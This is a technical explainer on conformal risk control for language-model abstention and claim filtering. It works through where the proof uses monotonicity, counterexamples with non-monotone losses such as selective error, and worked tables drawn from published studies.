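# Conformal risk control and non-monotone safety losses: why the guarantee fails and how it can be restored

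## What does conformal risk control promise, and what does it assume?

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting a threshold in a system built around a trained model, so that the system's average loss on new cases stays at or below a level chosen beforehand. It grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from one kind of loss, whether the set misses the right answer, to a much wider class. The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data and doesn't depend on how good the model is. But it requires that the loss never rise as the threshold becomes stricter, and some losses that matter for language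 model safety break that condition.

Conformal risk control can be applied to a question-answering system built on a trained language model that the developer no longer changes. For each question, the system produces an answer and a confidence score. It gives the answer if the score is above a threshold λ and otherwise replies "I don't know", so a larger λ is stricter. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues built such a system on Google's Gemini Pro in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). One of their scores is a match count. They sampled ten extra answers to the same question and had the model judge how many agreed with its main answer.

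The loss L(λ) is the harm or error on one case at threshold λ, a number between 0 and some maximum B. Here it is 1 if the system answers wrongly, and 0 if it answers correctly or declines. The risk R(λ) is the average loss over the whole population of cases. For this loss, the risk is the joint error, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. The selective error, the share of the system's answers that are wrong, can be much higher if the system often declines. The developer also needs a target α for the risk and a calibration set of n labelled cases not used in training.

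### The rule

The developer computes the loss of every calibration case at every candidate threshold and picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold passes, the developer uses the strictest one. The usual symbol for the chosen threshold is λ̂.

The B and the extra 1 on the left side account for the new case, which has not arrived yet. Without them, the left side would be the average loss on the calibration set. The new case's loss is unknown but cannot exceed B, so the calculation sets it to B. If the average over all n + 1 cases is at most α with that value, it is at most α whatever the new case's actual loss is.

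Suppose n = 99, α = 0.1 and B = 1. If the system gives k wrong answers on the calibration questions at some threshold, the condition becomes (k + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so k can be at most 9. The developer starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it until any further step would allow a tenth wrong answer. The correction doesn't change the limit at this sample size, because an error rate of 10/99 would exceed 0.1 anyway. With one more calibration question, plain averaging would permit ten wrong answers in 100, while conformal risk control would still permit only nine.

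Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the same arithmetic to decide when a response counts as matching the reference answer. They checked 100 pairs by hand and chose the lowest cut-off on a similarity scale that left four mistakes. Since (4 + 1)/101 is just under 0.05, they could say that their automatic grading understates the true error rate by at most five percentage points in expectation.

The formula also sets a minimum sample size, because B/(n + 1) must be at most α even when there are no calibration errors. For B = 1, a target of 10% needs at least 9 calibration cases, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999. With fewer cases, a question-answering system that follows the rule declines every question.

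### The assumptions

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the guarantee under five conditions.

- The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable: their joint distribution does not depend on their order, as when someone draws all of them independently from one population.
- The loss is bounded: no case can produce a loss above B, and the developer knows B in advance.
- The loss is right-continuous in λ: where it jumps as λ grows, its value at the jump is already the new one.
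- The strictest threshold is a safe endpoint: every case has a loss of at most α there.
- The loss is monotone: on every single case, it never rises as λ grows.

Exchangeability is the condition most likely to fail in use, since users and topics change after calibration. For independent cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at most α plus B times the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Because these distances add up, the bound soon becomes useless. If each of 99 calibration cases differs from the new case by only 0.01, the bound rises by 0.99B. The actual increase in loss may be far smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out a large one.

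A loss of 0 or 1 is automatically bounded, but some other losses have large bounds that require many calibration runs. For example, if the loss counts harmful steps in a run of at most 50 steps, and the target is 0.1 such steps per run, then B = 50 and the developer needs at least 499 calibration runs before any threshold can pass. An unbounded loss can be transformed to fit a bounded range, but the guarantee then covers only the transformed loss.

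Right-continuity is mostly a technicality, but a careless definition can violate it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues define their system so that it answers when the score is at least λ. Suppose the tenth most confident wrong answer among 99 has a score of 0.62. Every threshold just above 0.62 passes the test, so the formula returns their lower limit, 0.62. But at exactly 0.62, the system gives the tenth wrong answer. The problem goes away if the system answers only when the score is strictly above λ, or if λ is chosen as the smallest passing value on a finite grid.

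The joint error meets the remaining two conditions. A system that always declines has zero loss, which gives the safe endpoint. If the system declines a question at one threshold, it also declines it at every stricter one, and its answer does not depend on λ. So as the threshold gets stricter, the loss on a question can fall from 1 to 0 but cannot rise. The proof requires this for each question, not just for the average loss.

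### Conformal prediction as a special case

In ordinary conformal prediction, the system outputs a set of candidate answers. Each candidate y for an input x has a score s(x, y) that is high when y fits badly, and the set contains every candidate with a score of at most λ. A larger λ is more cautious because it gives a larger set. The loss is 1 if the true answer is outside the set and 0 if it is inside.

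With this miscoverage loss, the sum in the rule counts misses. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rule allows at most nine misses, so λ̂ is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. In general, λ̂ is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the same threshold as in split conformal prediction, the version that uses a separate calibration set. The expected loss is the probability of a miss, so bounding it by α = 0.1 guarantees that the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time.

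The joint error has the same form if we give each wrong answer its confidence score, give each right answer a score of minus infinity, and count the scores above λ. Conformal risk control also allows losses between 0 and 1. In a tumour-segmentation task, for example, Angelopoulos and colleagues control the fraction of tumour pixels that the system misses, which might be 0.07 on one image and 0.4 on another.

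### Two kinds of guarantee

Conformal risk control guarantees that E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α, where L(λ̂) is the loss on a new case at the chosen threshold λ̂. The expectation is over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. If a thousand developers each collected a calibration set, set a threshold and applied it to new questions, their expected average loss would be at most α, but an individual developer's threshold could still have a risk above α.

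We can calculate how often that happens in the question-answering example if we assume independent questions, no tied scores, and a model that would get a third of the questions wrong if it answered them all. The risk at λ̂ then varies between calibration sets like the tenth smallest of 99 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is exactly 0.1, but the risk exceeds 0.1 in about 46% of calibration draws and 0.15 in about 6%. A developer who reads "risk at most 10%" as a fact about their particular threshold would be wrong nearly half the time, though usually not by much.

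A high-probability guarantee meets that developer's need. It requires that R(λ̂) ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration draws. The user can then conclude that the deployed threshold meets the target unless the calibration set was among an unlucky fraction δ. The system becomes somewhat less useful because it has to decline more often. In the same example, with δ = 0.1, an exact binomial calculation allows five wrong answers among the 99 calibration questions instead of nine.

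An expectation guarantee implies only a weak bound on the risk from a single calibration. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, to show that the risk reaches α/δ with probability at most δ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this excludes nothing, because α/δ is 1. They also split the calibration data into several parts, calibrate on each and keep the strictest threshold, which brings the risk below about 2.7α with high probability. They left this version out of their experiments because compensating for the factor of 2.7 would make the system decline very often.

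Researchers differ on which guarantee to prefer. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that the expectation guarantee is easier to explain to non-statisticians, needs one parameter instead of two, and uses data better, because the gap between the achieved risk and α shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for high-probability methods. The review *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) argues that control with high probability over the calibration set may be more relevant in practice. The choice depends largely on how often the developer calibrates. For someone who recalibrates every week, risk averages out over many calibration sets, and the expectation guarantee applies to that average. Someone who calibrates once on 99 cases and deploys for a year has more reason to want the stronger, high-probability guarantee. With 10,000 cases the choice matters less, because the risk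 in the example would then vary by only about 0.3 percentage points around its mean.

Not all methods called "conformal risk control" have the same guarantee. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses the name for a procedure with a high-probability guarantee on the selective error. This procedure differs from the original in both the type of guarantee and the quantity it controls.

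### How little the method wastes

A rule that always declined would also satisfy E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α, so the upper bound alone does not make the method useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound as well. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the losses are never negative, and the chance that a case's loss jumps at any particular threshold named in advance is zero, then

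E[L(λ̂)] ≥ α − 2B/(n + 1).

*Conformal Risk Control* also shows that no correction smaller than 2B/(n + 1) would hold for every monotone loss. This lower bound on the risk also requires the risk at the loosest threshold to be above the target, a condition the theorem leaves unstated. For example, if a model errs on 3% of questions when it answers all of them, no threshold can raise its error rate to a 10% target.

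Their four experiments agree with the theory. In each, they randomly split the data 1,000 times, calibrated on one part and measured the risk on the rest. B is 1 in all four.

| Task | Calibration cases | Target α | Lower bound | Mean measured risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed tumour pixels | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0980 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Missed objects in photographs | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0995 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
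| Distance from the true class in a label hierarchy | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Answer quality in open-domain question answering | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2992 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

The mean risks are very close to the target. The risk on a single split can be further away, as the standard deviations show, although part of that spread comes from measuring the risk on a limited number of test cases.

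The condition about jumps excludes scores with many ties, such as the match count of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, which is a whole number from 0 to 10. On a set of reasoning questions about people's schedules, with 3,200 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the lower bound would be 0.0994 if the condition held, but the measured joint error with the match count averaged 0.065. The match count allows only a few distinct settings, so the loosest one that passes can have an error well below the target. The log-probability of the answer, a much finer score, came closer to the target, at 0.084. Yet the system declined about 22% of questions with the log-probability and only 11% with the match count, so a score can be more useful even if it leaves more of the permitted error unused.

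The rule adds the same B at every threshold, but at strict thresholds the largest loss the new case could incur may be far below B, so the rule can be more conservative than necessary. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that uses this slack while keeping the expectation guarantee. For a monotone loss under the conditions of the lower bound, this can bring the expected loss at most 2B/(n + 1) closer to its target, which is about 0.002 with B = 1 and a thousand calibration cases.

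## Which step of the proof needs monotonicity, and how badly can the guarantee fail?

Only one step of the proof in *Conformal Risk Control* uses monotonicity. The proof compares the chosen threshold λ̂ with λ′, the threshold the developer would choose if the new case's losses were known. The developer cannot compute λ′ in practice, so it appears only in the proof.

### The proof, step by step

1. Define λ′ as the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. Such a threshold exists because every case has a loss of at most α at the safe endpoint. Right-continuity ensures that the average is still at most α at λ′ itself, and not only just above it.
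2. Show that λ′ ≤ λ̂. The rule for λ̂ uses the same average, but with B in place of the new case's loss. Since that loss cannot exceed B, every threshold that passes the rule also meets the condition for λ′, so the smallest one that passes cannot lie below λ′. If no threshold passes, λ̂ is the strictest threshold there is, and the inequality still holds.
3. Conclude that the new case's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′. This is where monotonicity comes in: λ̂ is at least as strict as λ′, and the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter.
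4. Bound the expected loss at λ′. This threshold depends on the n + 1 cases as a collection and not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average loss there, which is at most α.

Together, the last two steps give E[L(λ̂)] ≤ E[L(λ′)] ≤ α.

The proof needs λ′ because exchangeability does not apply directly to λ̂. The rule for λ̂ uses B for the new case only, so λ̂ could change if that case swapped places with a calibration case. The proof first establishes the bound for λ′, which treats all cases alike, and Step 3 then carries it over to λ̂.

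If the loss is always 0 or 1, any violation of the guarantee must come from new cases whose loss is 0 at λ′ and 1 at the stricter threshold λ̂. When the new case has a loss of 1 at λ′, replacing that loss by B = 1 changes nothing, so λ′ passes the rule and λ̂ = λ′. The two thresholds can therefore differ only when the new case has zero loss at λ′. A monotone loss would then stay at 0 at λ̂, but without monotonicity it can rise to 1.

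*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the proof in much the same way and calls monotonicity "necessary and sufficient" for its conclusion. Monotonicity is sufficient given the other assumptions, but a particular loss can satisfy the conclusion without it, because step 3 only has to hold on average. The counterexample below, for instance, meets its target when there are few thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) cites monotonicity for step 2 as well, but that step follows from the definitions alone.

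### A loss that breaks the guarantee

Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial loss to prove that the guarantee can fail. It has N unsafe thresholds and one strictest threshold. At each unsafe threshold, the loss on a case is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently across cases and thresholds. At the strictest threshold, the loss is always 0. Because p is above α, the risk is too high at every threshold except the strictest.

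This loss meets every condition of the theorem except monotonicity. The cases are independent draws, no loss exceeds 1, the strictest threshold is a safe endpoint, and the loss is right-continuous if it stays constant from each threshold up to the next. But a case with zero loss at one threshold can have a loss of 1 at the next stricter one. With p = 0.2 and 1,000 unsafe thresholds, the loss on a single case goes from 0 to 1 about 160 times as the threshold tightens.

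Let q be the probability that a particular unsafe threshold passes the rule. It passes if at most (n + 1)α − 1 of the n calibration cases have a loss of 1 there, so q is a binomial probability. Because the flips at different thresholds are independent, the probability that no unsafe threshold passes is (1 − q)^N. In that event the developer uses the strictest threshold and the new case has zero loss. Otherwise λ̂ is one of the unsafe thresholds. The new case's flips are independent of the calibration data, so its loss there is 1 with probability p, however good the calibration losses looked. Hence

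E[L(λ̂)] = p(1 − (1 − q)^N).

With n = 99 and α = 0.1 again, a threshold passes if it makes at most nine calibration errors. If p = 0.2, each unsafe threshold makes about 20 errors on average, and the probability that it makes nine or fewer is q ≈ 0.0027.

| Unsafe thresholds N | Chance that the rule selects an unsafe threshold | Expected loss (target 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.047 |
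| 260 | 50% | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.186 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.200 |

The expected loss first exceeds the target at N = 260 and then approaches 0.2, the risk of every unsafe threshold.

At N = 100 the expectation guarantee still holds, because the average risk over calibration draws is less than half the permitted level. But the developer deploys a threshold with zero risk in 77% of draws and one with twice the permitted risk in the other 23%.

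The zero loss at the strictest threshold makes this example look milder than it needs to be. The theorem only asks for a loss of at most α there. Suppose that the strictest setting has a loss of exactly 0.1 on every case, perhaps because declining a question has a cost of its own. The expected loss is then

α + (p − α)(1 − (1 − q)^N),

which is above α even with a single unsafe threshold. At N = 100 it is 0.123 instead of 0.047. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, use a similar construction, with a risk of exactly α at the strictest threshold, to show that some excess over the target is unavoidable for this rule in general.

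### Selection by luck

The average calibration loss at any single unsafe threshold is an unbiased estimate of its risk. It has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and it falls low enough to pass in about one of every 375 calibration draws. A developer who chose that threshold before seeing the calibration data would rarely be misled.

But the rule searches all the thresholds and takes the loosest one whose average loss looks safe. If a thousand thresholds are unsafe, on average 2.7 of them will pass by luck. Those that pass average 8.5 errors per 99 calibration cases, or about 8.5%, although their true risk is 20%. Choosing this way favours thresholds whose risk is underestimated. Prinster and colleagues warn of the same bias when a developer has several candidate policies (rules for choosing an agent's actions) and deploys the most aggressive one that still looks safe.

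The correction built into conformal risk control does not address this, because the added B makes the rule stricter by about one error no matter how many thresholds the developer searches.

A monotone loss needs no further correction because a finer grid adds no new chances to meet the error limit by luck. With the joint error from the question-answering example, the number of calibration errors can only fall as λ grows, so it crosses the limit of nine once, and adding thresholds only locates that crossing more precisely. With the coin flips, each added threshold is another chance for the error count to fall within the limit by luck.

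The direction of the search also matters when the loss is non-monotone. With a monotone loss, all the passing thresholds lie together at the strict end, so the developer can start from the strictest threshold and relax it until the test fails. The formula for λ̂, however, selects the smallest passing threshold, even if stricter ones fail. In the coin-flip example, a search from the strict end goes wrong only if the first unsafe threshold it reaches passes by chance, so the expected loss would be pq, or about 0.0005. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their counterexample does not cover this version of the method, but Prinster and colleagues report that searching from the strict end is not enough by itself to guarantee α for every loss.

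### A falling average is not enough

The theorem needs a monotone loss, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) accordingly requires the loss to be monotone for every possible input and true answer. A monotone risk is a weaker property, since it means only that the average loss over the population never rises, and the loss on individual cases may still go up and down.

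The coin-flip loss shows that monotone population risk is not enough for the guarantee to hold. Its population risk is p at all the unsafe thresholds and 0 at the strictest, so the risk is monotone, yet the guarantee fails. The loss violates the monotonicity condition because it rises from 0 to 1 on individual cases as the threshold gets stricter. Aldirawi and colleagues attribute the non-monotonicity to the population averages, but a fall from p to 0 is consistent with monotonicity.

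The guarantee can also fail when the risk falls steadily as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose the error probability declines from 0.20 at the loosest threshold to 0.16 at the strictest unsafe one, with a thousand unsafe thresholds and independent flips as before. Each unsafe threshold passes with probability at least 0.0027, so at least one passes in at least 93% of calibration draws. The selected threshold then has a risk of at least 0.16, so the expected loss is at least 0.149, against a target of 0.1. A developer who sees average loss fall as the threshold gets stricter therefore has not established the condition that the proof uses.

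The guarantee fails because the risk estimates contain errors and the rule searches many estimates whose errors differ. A rise in the population risk at stricter settings does not cause a failure by itself. With unlimited calibration data and a fixed finite set of thresholds, the calibration averages would equal the true risks, so any threshold that passed would be safe. If the risk dipped below α and then rose again at stricter settings, the rule could select a threshold in the dip.

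A monotone risk is enough for an earlier method with a high-probability guarantee. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) computes an upper confidence bound at each threshold, which lies below the true risk with probability at most δ. The method then chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at λ and at every stricter threshold. It can therefore select an unsafe threshold only if the bound is below α at the strictest unsafe threshold. That threshold is fixed by the population and not by the calibration data, so its bound is wrong with probability at most δ. In the coin-flip example, the method would thus select an unsafe threshold with probability at most δ for any N.

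Bates and colleagues need a larger safety margin to do this. Their simplest bound, which they include only as an illustration, adds √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) to the calibration average. With n = 99 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.108, which exceeds the target of 0.1. Their sharper bounds are designed to reduce the margin. Conformal risk control can use a much smaller correction because it relies on the loss being monotone on each case.

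### How much does the counterexample prove?

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, there is a non-monotone loss whose expected value is at least B − ε, where B is the maximum possible loss. Angelopoulos later summarised this by writing that the method "can fail arbitrarily badly". We can show the result for B = 1 by choosing p close to 1 and adding unsafe thresholds until the chance that at least one of them passes exceeds p. The expected loss is then greater than p², which is close to 1.

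As mathematics this is correct, and it rules out any universal guarantee below B for non-monotone losses. As a forecast of what will happen to a developer it is much less informative, because the number of thresholds needed grows absurdly fast. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, with zero loss at the strictest threshold, the formula gives these values:

| Risk p of each unsafe threshold | Chance q that one passes | Unsafe thresholds needed for an expected loss above 0.1 |
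|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.060 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.0027 | 260 |
| 0.3 | 0.0000005 | about 810,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | about 2 × 10⁷⁷ |

A very harmful threshold almost never looks safe on 99 cases. Thresholds with a loss only slightly above the target often do, but choosing one does little harm. With 100 unsafe thresholds, the expected loss peaks at about 0.155, when p is about 0.16. This is a serious miss for a target of 0.1, but far below 1. The comfortable result at N = 100 in the first table therefore depended on the choice of p = 0.2.

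The violation shrinks quickly with more calibration data. With 999 cases instead of 99, the worst expected loss over 100 unsafe thresholds falls to about 0.115. For p = 0.2, the number of thresholds needed to break the guarantee rises from 260 to more than 10¹⁷. Aldirawi and colleagues prove a general bound: with m thresholds and n calibration cases, the excess over α is at most of order √(log m / n).

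Most losses also behave very differently from independent flips. When λ is a cut-off on a confidence score, a small change in λ affects the loss only on the few cases whose scores lie between the old and new values. Neighbouring averages are then nearly identical, so a thousand thresholds act like far fewer independent ones. If the thousand thresholds fall into 20 blocks of 50, with one coin flip per case for each block, the expected loss at p = 0.2 falls from 0.186 to 0.010. At p = 0.15, however, the same 20 blocks still give an expected loss of about 0.106, just above the target.

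Measured failures on real data have been small so far. Angelopoulos tested the uncorrected rule on an image classifier that could abstain, using 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% on the images it classified. Accuracy came out very slightly below 90%, and he estimated that the threshold's dependence on the calibration data could add about 0.006 to the expected loss. For a tumour-segmentation task with 500 calibration images, where the loss was the share of pixels marked as tumour that were healthy, he estimated 0.00007. He obtained both estimates by resampling the calibration data, but did not prove that this method is accurate.

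Aldirawi and colleagues found something similar in object detection. Their loss combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many, so it could rise or fall as the threshold changed. With 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target of 0.33, the uncorrected rule's mean risk over 3,000 random splits was close to the target. The measured risk exceeded the target in about 48% of splits, but this doesn't indicate failure, because a monotone loss can exceed its target nearly as often, as in the question-answering example (46%). Prinster and colleagues did see the rule miss its target at several risk levels, but on synthetic losses.

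These results give some reason to expect modest errors when λ is a cut-off on one model's scores and there are hundreds or thousands of calibration cases. They are weaker evidence for other uses of λ, such as when each value stands for a separately trained model or a differently worded prompt. Neighbouring settings may then share few errors, which would make the coin-flip calculation a more realistic guide.

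## Which abstention and filtering losses of language models are monotone?

A developer can usually check whether a loss is monotone without collecting data, by asking whether a stricter threshold could ever raise the loss on an individual case.

The joint error of a system that abstains is monotone, as in the question-answering example, because a stricter threshold can remove wrong answers but never add them.

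Monotonicity relies on the answer staying the same at every threshold and on declining adding no loss. Suppose the system instead hands declined questions to a second model, and the loss counts that model's mistakes. If the first model gets a question right and the second gets it wrong, the loss on that question rises from 0 to 1 when a stricter threshold makes the first model decline. The loss can also fail to be monotone for agents that take many steps, because blocking one action changes what happens afterwards.

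### What a joint-error target leaves out

The selective error is the probability that an answer is wrong, which is what a reader wants to know. It equals the joint error divided by the share of questions the system answers. With a joint error of 10%, a system that answers 50% of questions gets 20% of its answers wrong, and one that answers 20% of questions gets 50% wrong.

A system can meet a joint-error target by declining questions at random. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong and its confidence score is unrelated to whether it is right. For α = 0.1, conformal risk control picks a threshold at which the system declines about half of the questions. The joint error is then about 10%, which meets the target, but 20% of the answers the system gives are still wrong.

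The experiments of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues on schedule questions show how much the two quantities can differ in practice. The target was a joint error of 0.1. Dividing their average joint error by the average share of questions answered gives an approximate selective error:

| Score | Calibration cases | Joint error | Questions declined | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 15 | 4.1% | 60.2% | 10.3% |
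| Log-probability | 3,200 | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |
| Match count | 3,200 | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |

With 15 calibration cases, the joint error was half as large as with 3,200, but the system answered half as many questions, so its answers were about equally reliable.

The joint error is still the right quantity for some purposes. If declining is harmless, an operator who has to pay for the damage from wrong answers needs to know how many occur per thousand questions, which the joint error measures. A system can also reach any joint-error target by declining more, whereas a selective-error target of 5% may be out of reach if even the most confident answers are wrong 8% of the time.

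A monotone loss also does not protect against bad labels. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied systems that translate questions into SQL database queries. They sampled 50 candidate queries per question, grouped those that returned the same result, and used the share in the largest group as the confidence score. They applied conformal risk control to the joint error at α = 0.10. They counted an answer as correct if its query returned the expected result on the one database supplied with the benchmark.

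Two SQL experts who did not see those labels judged the answers of two of the models and found joint errors of 20.0% and 17.2%. The labels were too lenient, partly because two queries with different meanings can return the same table on a particular database. The guarantee covers the loss as the calibration labels define it.

### Selective error on ten answers

Users care about the selective error, so a developer might want to control it directly. Suppose a system answers ten questions. Ranked from most to least confident, its answers are right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. As the threshold gets stricter, the system drops answers from the bottom of this list.

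| Answers kept | Wrong answers among them | Joint error | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 | **0.25** |
| 7 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | **0.20** |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | **0.25** |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **0.00** |

The joint error never rises as we move down the table. The selective error falls to 0.25, rises to 0.33, falls to 0.20 and rises to 0.50. For a target of 0.25, the safe thresholds are those that keep eight, five, four or one answers. They form three groups separated by unsafe thresholds.

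On any calibration set, removing a right answer raises the selective error if at least one wrong answer remains, because the total shrinks while the number of wrong answers stays the same. To keep the selective error from ever rising as answers are removed, the score must rank every right answer above every wrong one.

Unsafe thresholds lie between the safe ones, so the result depends on how the developer searches. Choosing the loosest safe threshold keeps eight answers. Starting from the strictest threshold and relaxing it until the first failure keeps only one. A binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range, ends at eight answers if it first tries the threshold that keeps five, and at one answer if it first tries the threshold that keeps six. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a binary search to control the selective error in 2017, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues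 object that it may not find a threshold that meets the target when the loss is non-monotone.

### The linearized selective loss

Conformal risk control needs a loss for each case, but the selective error is a ratio of two population shares. Angelopoulos gets around this by rewriting the requirement. The selective error is at most α when

P(answered and wrong) ≤ α · P(answered).

Moving the right-hand side to the left and adding α to both sides gives

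E[1{answered and wrong} − α·1{answered} + α] ≤ α,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The expression in square brackets is the linearized selective loss. It lies between 0 and 1, so B = 1.

| Model's answer | Loss if the system answers | Loss if it declines | Effect of a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | α | falls from 1 to α |
| Right | 0 | α | rises from 0 to α |

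The loss is therefore non-monotone on every question the model would answer correctly. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the threshold, it equals 1 − α for each wrong answer given plus α for each right answer withheld. With α = 0.1, withholding nine right answers raises the loss as much as withholding one wrong answer lowers it.

Each case's loss changes only once, at its own confidence score, whereas in the coin-flip counterexample it changed hundreds of times. This helps explain why Angelopoulos estimated an excess of only about 0.006 in his image-classification test. But the difference between the linearized risk and α equals the answer rate multiplied by the difference between the selective error and α. If the system answers few questions, the selective error can therefore be far above α while the linearized risk is only slightly above it.

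The uninformative score from the earlier example shows this. If the system answers k of the calibration questions and gets w of them wrong, the rule of conformal risk control simplifies to

(w + 1)/(k + 1) ≤ α.

For α = 0.1, a threshold passes only if the system answers at least nine calibration questions, and if it answers exactly nine, all must be correct. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and the model gets 20% of questions wrong, independently of its score. Some threshold passes by luck in about 19% of calibration draws, and in the other 81% the system declines every question. The selective error is 20%, twice the target, although the expected linearized loss exceeds α by less than 0.02.

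The strictest threshold provides no safety margin against such errors. Declining every question gives a joint error of zero but a linearized loss of exactly α.

The expectation guarantee for this loss, when it holds, applies to all answers pooled over calibration draws. Suppose half of the draws produce a system that answers 80% of questions and gets 5% of those answers wrong, while the other half produce one that answers 10% of questions and gets 40% of those answers wrong. Overall, 8.9% of answers are wrong, so the guarantee holds at α = 0.1, but half of the draws produce a system with a selective error of 40%.

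### When a stricter threshold does raise accuracy

Confidence thresholds are useful largely because being more selective usually improves accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which selective accuracy (1 minus the selective error) never falls as the threshold rises.

Raising the threshold from a to b removes the answers with confidence between a and b. The accuracy before the change is a weighted average of the accuracies of the removed and remaining answers, so accuracy rises or stays level exactly when the removed answers are no more accurate than the remaining ones. The theorem requires this for every a and b. Doku calls a range that violates it an inversion zone.

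If more confident answers are always at least as likely to be right, raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy among the remaining answers. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, three equally common confidence levels could have accuracies of 60%, 50% and 90%, from lowest to highest confidence. The middle level is less accurate than the lowest, but accuracy among the remaining answers still rises from 67% to 70% to 90% as the threshold removes the lowest level and then the middle one.

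Doku's evidence comes from film recommendation, online shopping and hospital records, and does not include language models. On 10,000 hospital stays, a model assigned patients to care pathways with 35% accuracy overall. Accuracy rose with each stricter confidence threshold tested, reaching 64% on the most confident 23% of cases and 99% on the most confident 0.9%.

Results on the film ratings were mixed. The confidence score was the number of past ratings available for a prediction. When the test users were new to the system, abstaining on the 25% of predictions with the least data reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.057 to 1.012, and the error did not rise at any step as abstention increased to that level.

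When the test ratings came from a later period than the training ratings, the error fell from 1.027 without abstention to 1.021 at 10% abstention, but rose to 1.035 at 25%, which was worse than not abstaining. Re-estimating the thresholds on recent ratings did not help. Using the disagreement between five models as the score worked better, and the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 with only one small rise.

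Doku's explanation is that a count of past ratings reflects how much data the model had, but not whether tastes have since changed. A language model could plausibly fail in the same way if it remains confident in answers that have become outdated since its training. Doku acknowledges that the film data are the main evidence for this kind of failure. The positive results also rest on coarse checks, with five confidence bands for the hospital data and at most three for each shopping data set, so an inversion within a band would go undetected.

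If the condition holds, the safe thresholds form a single block in the population, because the selective error stays at or below α once it reaches that level. Any separate blocks in the calibration data are then due to sampling noise. But the linearized loss still rises whenever the system withholds a correct answer, so the proof of conformal risk control does not apply.

### Filtering claims from a long answer

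Long answers often mix true and false statements, and removing the doubtful ones can be more useful than declining to answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used GPT-4 to split its own output into claims. They scored each claim for confidence and removed those below a threshold. Their loss is 1 if the reference material does not support every remaining claim, and 0 otherwise.

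This loss is monotone because a stricter threshold only removes claims, so an output with no false claims cannot acquire one. Removing every claim gives zero loss, so a safe threshold always exists. Calibration requires only one number per output, which *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes as the highest score among the unsupported claims. The developer can then choose the threshold by ordinary conformal prediction.

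Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three data sets and labelled the claims themselves. On biographies, the share of outputs without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80% after the filter removed about half of the claims. On mathematics problems, this share rose by about 15 percentage points after the filter removed about 10% of the claims.

The loss is strict because one false claim counts as much as ten. A developer might prefer to control the share of false claims among those kept, but on a single output that share can rise as the confidence threshold rises. Suppose an output has a false claim with confidence 0.9 and true claims with confidence 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 removes all three true claims and keeps the false one, so the share rises from 1/4 to 1.

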